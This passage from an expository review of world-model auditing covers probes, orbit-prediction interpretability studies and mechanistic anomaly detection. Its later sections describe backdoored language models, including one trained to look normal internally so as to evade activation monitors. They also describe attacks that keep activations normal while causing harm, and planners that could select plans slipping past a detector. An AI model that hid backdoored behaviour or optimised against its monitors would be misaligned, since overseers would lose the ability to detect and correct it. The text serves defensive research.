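A latent state with two features shows how both can be true. Suppose the second feature is speed, and an action changes the features by (10, 1) while the model predicts (10, −2). The cosine between the two changes is 0.96, although the predicted speed change has the wrong sign and is twice as large as the real one. The large negative R² values also follow roughly from the geometry. If the predicted effects are unrelated to the real ones and g times as large, their squared error is 1 + g² times that of predicting no effect, so R² = −g². For g between 1.7 and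 2.6, R² ranges from −2.9 to −6.8, close to the measured range.

This kind of error matters for safeguards that measure the distance between latent states. Cao and Bansal's filter, for example, compares the whole predicted state with the whole encoded one. A mistake about speed may add little to that distance even when speed determines whether the robot can stop in time. A probe for speed could detect the mistake.

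In all 11 cases, the probe was less accurate on the imagined outcome than on the real one, but only some models showed the severe failure. None of the five PreJEPA predictors did, and on Finger Spin only one of the three LeWorldModel versions did. PreJEPA had a different problem on Cheetah, where it predicted that actions would have almost no effect. An engineer therefore cannot infer from one model's audit how another will do, even if the two differ only in their random starting weights.

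Vakalis also used a simpler measure without the gates, the error in task quantities read from the model's predicted states. Across five released sizes of TD-MPC2, the runner earned less reward as this error grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90. All five models had small, nearly equal errors in predicting reward. The largest model had one of the lowest reward errors but the highest error in the task quantities, and its performance collapsed. Measuring the task quantities therefore revealed a problem that the usual measure of fit did not, although five related models on one task are limited evidence.

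The simpler measure and the gated audit can also disagree. LeWorldModel's error on the simpler measure was less than half that of a TD-MPC2 model trained for the task, yet it failed the gated audit more severely than any other model family. Vakalis did not test whether the failure led to worse plans.

### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Researchers use probes to look for a quantity in a trained model. They can also look for a mechanism by checking what the model learns easily in further training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems.

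Those orbits follow Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model already represented these quantities, it should need only a little more training to output the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces for orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

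They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. To describe what it had learned, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they repeated this with a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered the correct law every time.

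Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. The models' top predictions for the next move were legal about 90% of the time. Yet when the researchers trained one type of model to output the whole board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves. It had apparently kept little beyond what it needed to predict the next move. A robot's world model might likewise merge two situations that look alike for the next few frames but differ in whether the robot can stop safely.

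The method's weakness is that further training changes the model. A poor result shows that the model was not ready to learn about force, but not how it made its original predictions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the released orbit model's failure to its input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting vector, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A model without an accurate map of positions can hardly compute the distance r, let alone the force.

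They then trained new models on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each model could use. The table shows how well a linear probe could read the force on the planet and the parameters of its elliptical orbit.

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The equation of motion suggests why. Let rₜ be the planet's position at time t and m its mass. Over a short time step Δt,

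rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + (F/m)Δt².

A model that receives only two positions needs something like the force to predict the next one. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Isaac Newton explained them. Models that received more positions also predicted more accurately over long stretches, because fitting many points makes them less sensitive to noise.

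These two mechanisms would lead to different predictions if a collision changed the planet's velocity. The force-based model could presumably predict the new path from the two latest positions, while the ellipse-fitting model would fit one ellipse to positions from before and after the collision. An ensemble of ellipse-fitting models might agree on the wrong path. An engineer who knew the mechanism could anticipate this failure before a collision happened. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suspect that models need the underlying law to handle situations radically unlike their training data, but they present this as speculation.

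### What probes can miss

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found the ellipse because they knew Kepler's work and thought to look for one. They acknowledge that people must know in advance what to probe for, and that a fully automatic method would have to search the latent state for such relationships itself. Similarly, an engineer who probes a robot's model only for walls and doors will not discover that it does not account for friction.

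A successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information the probe reads. In the orbit experiment, a probe read the force fairly well from the model with 100 positions, although that model seems to have relied on the ellipse. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the situation are readable, a standard probe cannot determine which one the model uses. Results can also depend on how researchers label the data. In earlier work on Othello that Vafa and colleagues cite, labelling the pieces by colour gave different results from labelling them by whose turn it was.

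A stronger test is to change the quantity inside the model and see whether its predictions change accordingly. Vakalis cites a 2026 workshop paper by Xinyu Zhang that probes learned environment simulators and intervenes on directions in their latent states. This kind of test can show that a model uses a quantity, but not that the model uses it correctly.

Researchers also have to choose where to place the probe. Vakalis looked for the current task quantity in six parts of DreamerV3 at each of four saved versions. Only the scores from which the model computes the probabilities of its latent categories passed at all four. The model continues a rollout from the sampled categories and its memory of earlier steps, and neither of these passed at any version. A successful probe can therefore read information that the rollout has lost. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present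 in a form that a nonlinear probe could read.

Engineers still have to test actions, because the audit's last two gates require real outcomes. The audit also covers only the quantity, time span and actions that Vakalis chose. When Vakalis compared several models on the same starting situations, the results varied with the source of the actions. The largest TD-MPC2 model reversed the direction of some effects and greatly exaggerated them, depending on whether the actions came from a trained policy or were random. The actions a planner selects could give different results again.

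The audit can also be inconclusive. Vakalis tried another version of it on three TD-MPC2 runs, each at two stages of training, with two sources of actions and two sizes of action. None of the 24 combinations reached the final gate, so the audit did not establish whether the models predicted the effects of actions correctly. An engineer should not count such a result as a pass.

A planner can exploit a probe if the probe's reading is part of the plan's score. If a probe reads the distance to a wall with random errors whose standard deviation is 2 centimetres, the largest reading among 1,000 plans that come equally close to the wall will be about 6.5 centimetres too large on average, because of the optimizer's curse.

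Research on language models suggests that the danger is real. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites work in which attackers crafted inputs that caused harmful behaviour while keeping the model's internal activity close to normal, so detectors that examined this activity missed the behaviour. These attackers set out to deceive the detector, whereas a planner only searches for a high score and controls only the robot's actions. But if the detector's output is part of that score, the search could find actions that evade the detector without the planner having any intention to deceive.

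### Detecting unusual internal causes

Mechanistic anomaly detection combines features of interpretability and uncertainty estimation. The engineer collects cases in which the model is known to work normally, then flags any new output that the model seems to have produced by a different mechanism. The engineer doesn't have to describe either mechanism. In principle, such a method could distinguish plans with identical predicted observations, as in the vault example. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that the main obstacle is dividing a network into its mechanisms. The leading current methods identify which learned features are active for an input, but not the mechanisms in the network's weights.

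Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler detectors on two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions that the models answered normally, then had to distinguish the two behaviours on harder questions with new names. Many of the detectors applied familiar out-of-distribution scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, to the network's internal activity instead of its input. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for four of the ten tasks.

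| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was no better than chance on some other tasks. Weak training explained only part of this. Some models barely learned the faulty rule, but Llama did learn to behave differently on both of the last two tasks. The population task was also flawed because the correct answers were nearly all "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones.

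Using several detectors did not solve the problem. Results from detectors based on internal activity rose and fell together across tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons. Detectors that estimated how parts of the network influenced the answer were more independent, but simply combining the two types did not improve performance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

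Keenan and colleagues avoid internal activity altogether and check whether two outputs depend on the same weights:

1. Make many copies of the model with slightly different weights, chosen so that they still do reasonably well on the trusted cases.
2. For each copy, compute its loss on every trusted case and on the new input. For the new input, the loss measures how far the copy departs from the original model's output.
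3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of the trusted cases across the copies. Flag the input if the correlation is low.

Suppose four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted case. If their losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the correlation is 1, so the two outputs probably rely on similar weights. If the new losses are instead 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is zero, and the new output may have an unusual cause.

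They tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. They argue on theoretical grounds that a backdoor must rely largely on weights that can change without affecting normal performance, because otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. Losses on inputs with the trigger should therefore respond to different weight changes than losses on normal inputs do. The table shows AUROC for three backdoors in the language model Gemma 2-2B.

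| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four earlier methods | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to look normal internally | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are strong results, particularly for the model trained to hide its backdoor. However, that training was designed to evade detectors that monitor internal activity, not this method. The method also needs more computation than the others and a trusted set in which both the answers and their internal causes are normal. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger.

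Neither paper tests a world model, and an ordinary error may be harder to detect than a backdoor. No score computed only from the input and fixed weights, including the correlation of losses, can distinguish an icy floor that looks dry from a dry one. The method would also miss a shortcut that the model uses in the trusted cases. If the model always predicts that robots will pass through at one spot in the image, it will predict this in the same way after somebody moves the door.

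The method may be more useful for plans that exploit unusual parts of a model. In a preliminary test on a backdoored image classifier, Keenan and colleagues grouped images by the correlation of their losses. Ordinary images, images altered to make the classifier err, and images from another data set formed separate clusters. Adversarial plans might stand out similarly, but the altered images were not designed to fool the detector.

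Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and applying their slower method to the cases it flags. For a planner, this arrangement would miss any bad plan that the faster detector accepted. An engineer could instead use ensemble disagreement during the search and apply the slower method to every plan the robot is about to execute, so that the search would not directly optimise plans against the slower method. But if the planner kept proposing new plans until one passed, it would still be selecting for bad plans that the method wrongly accepts.
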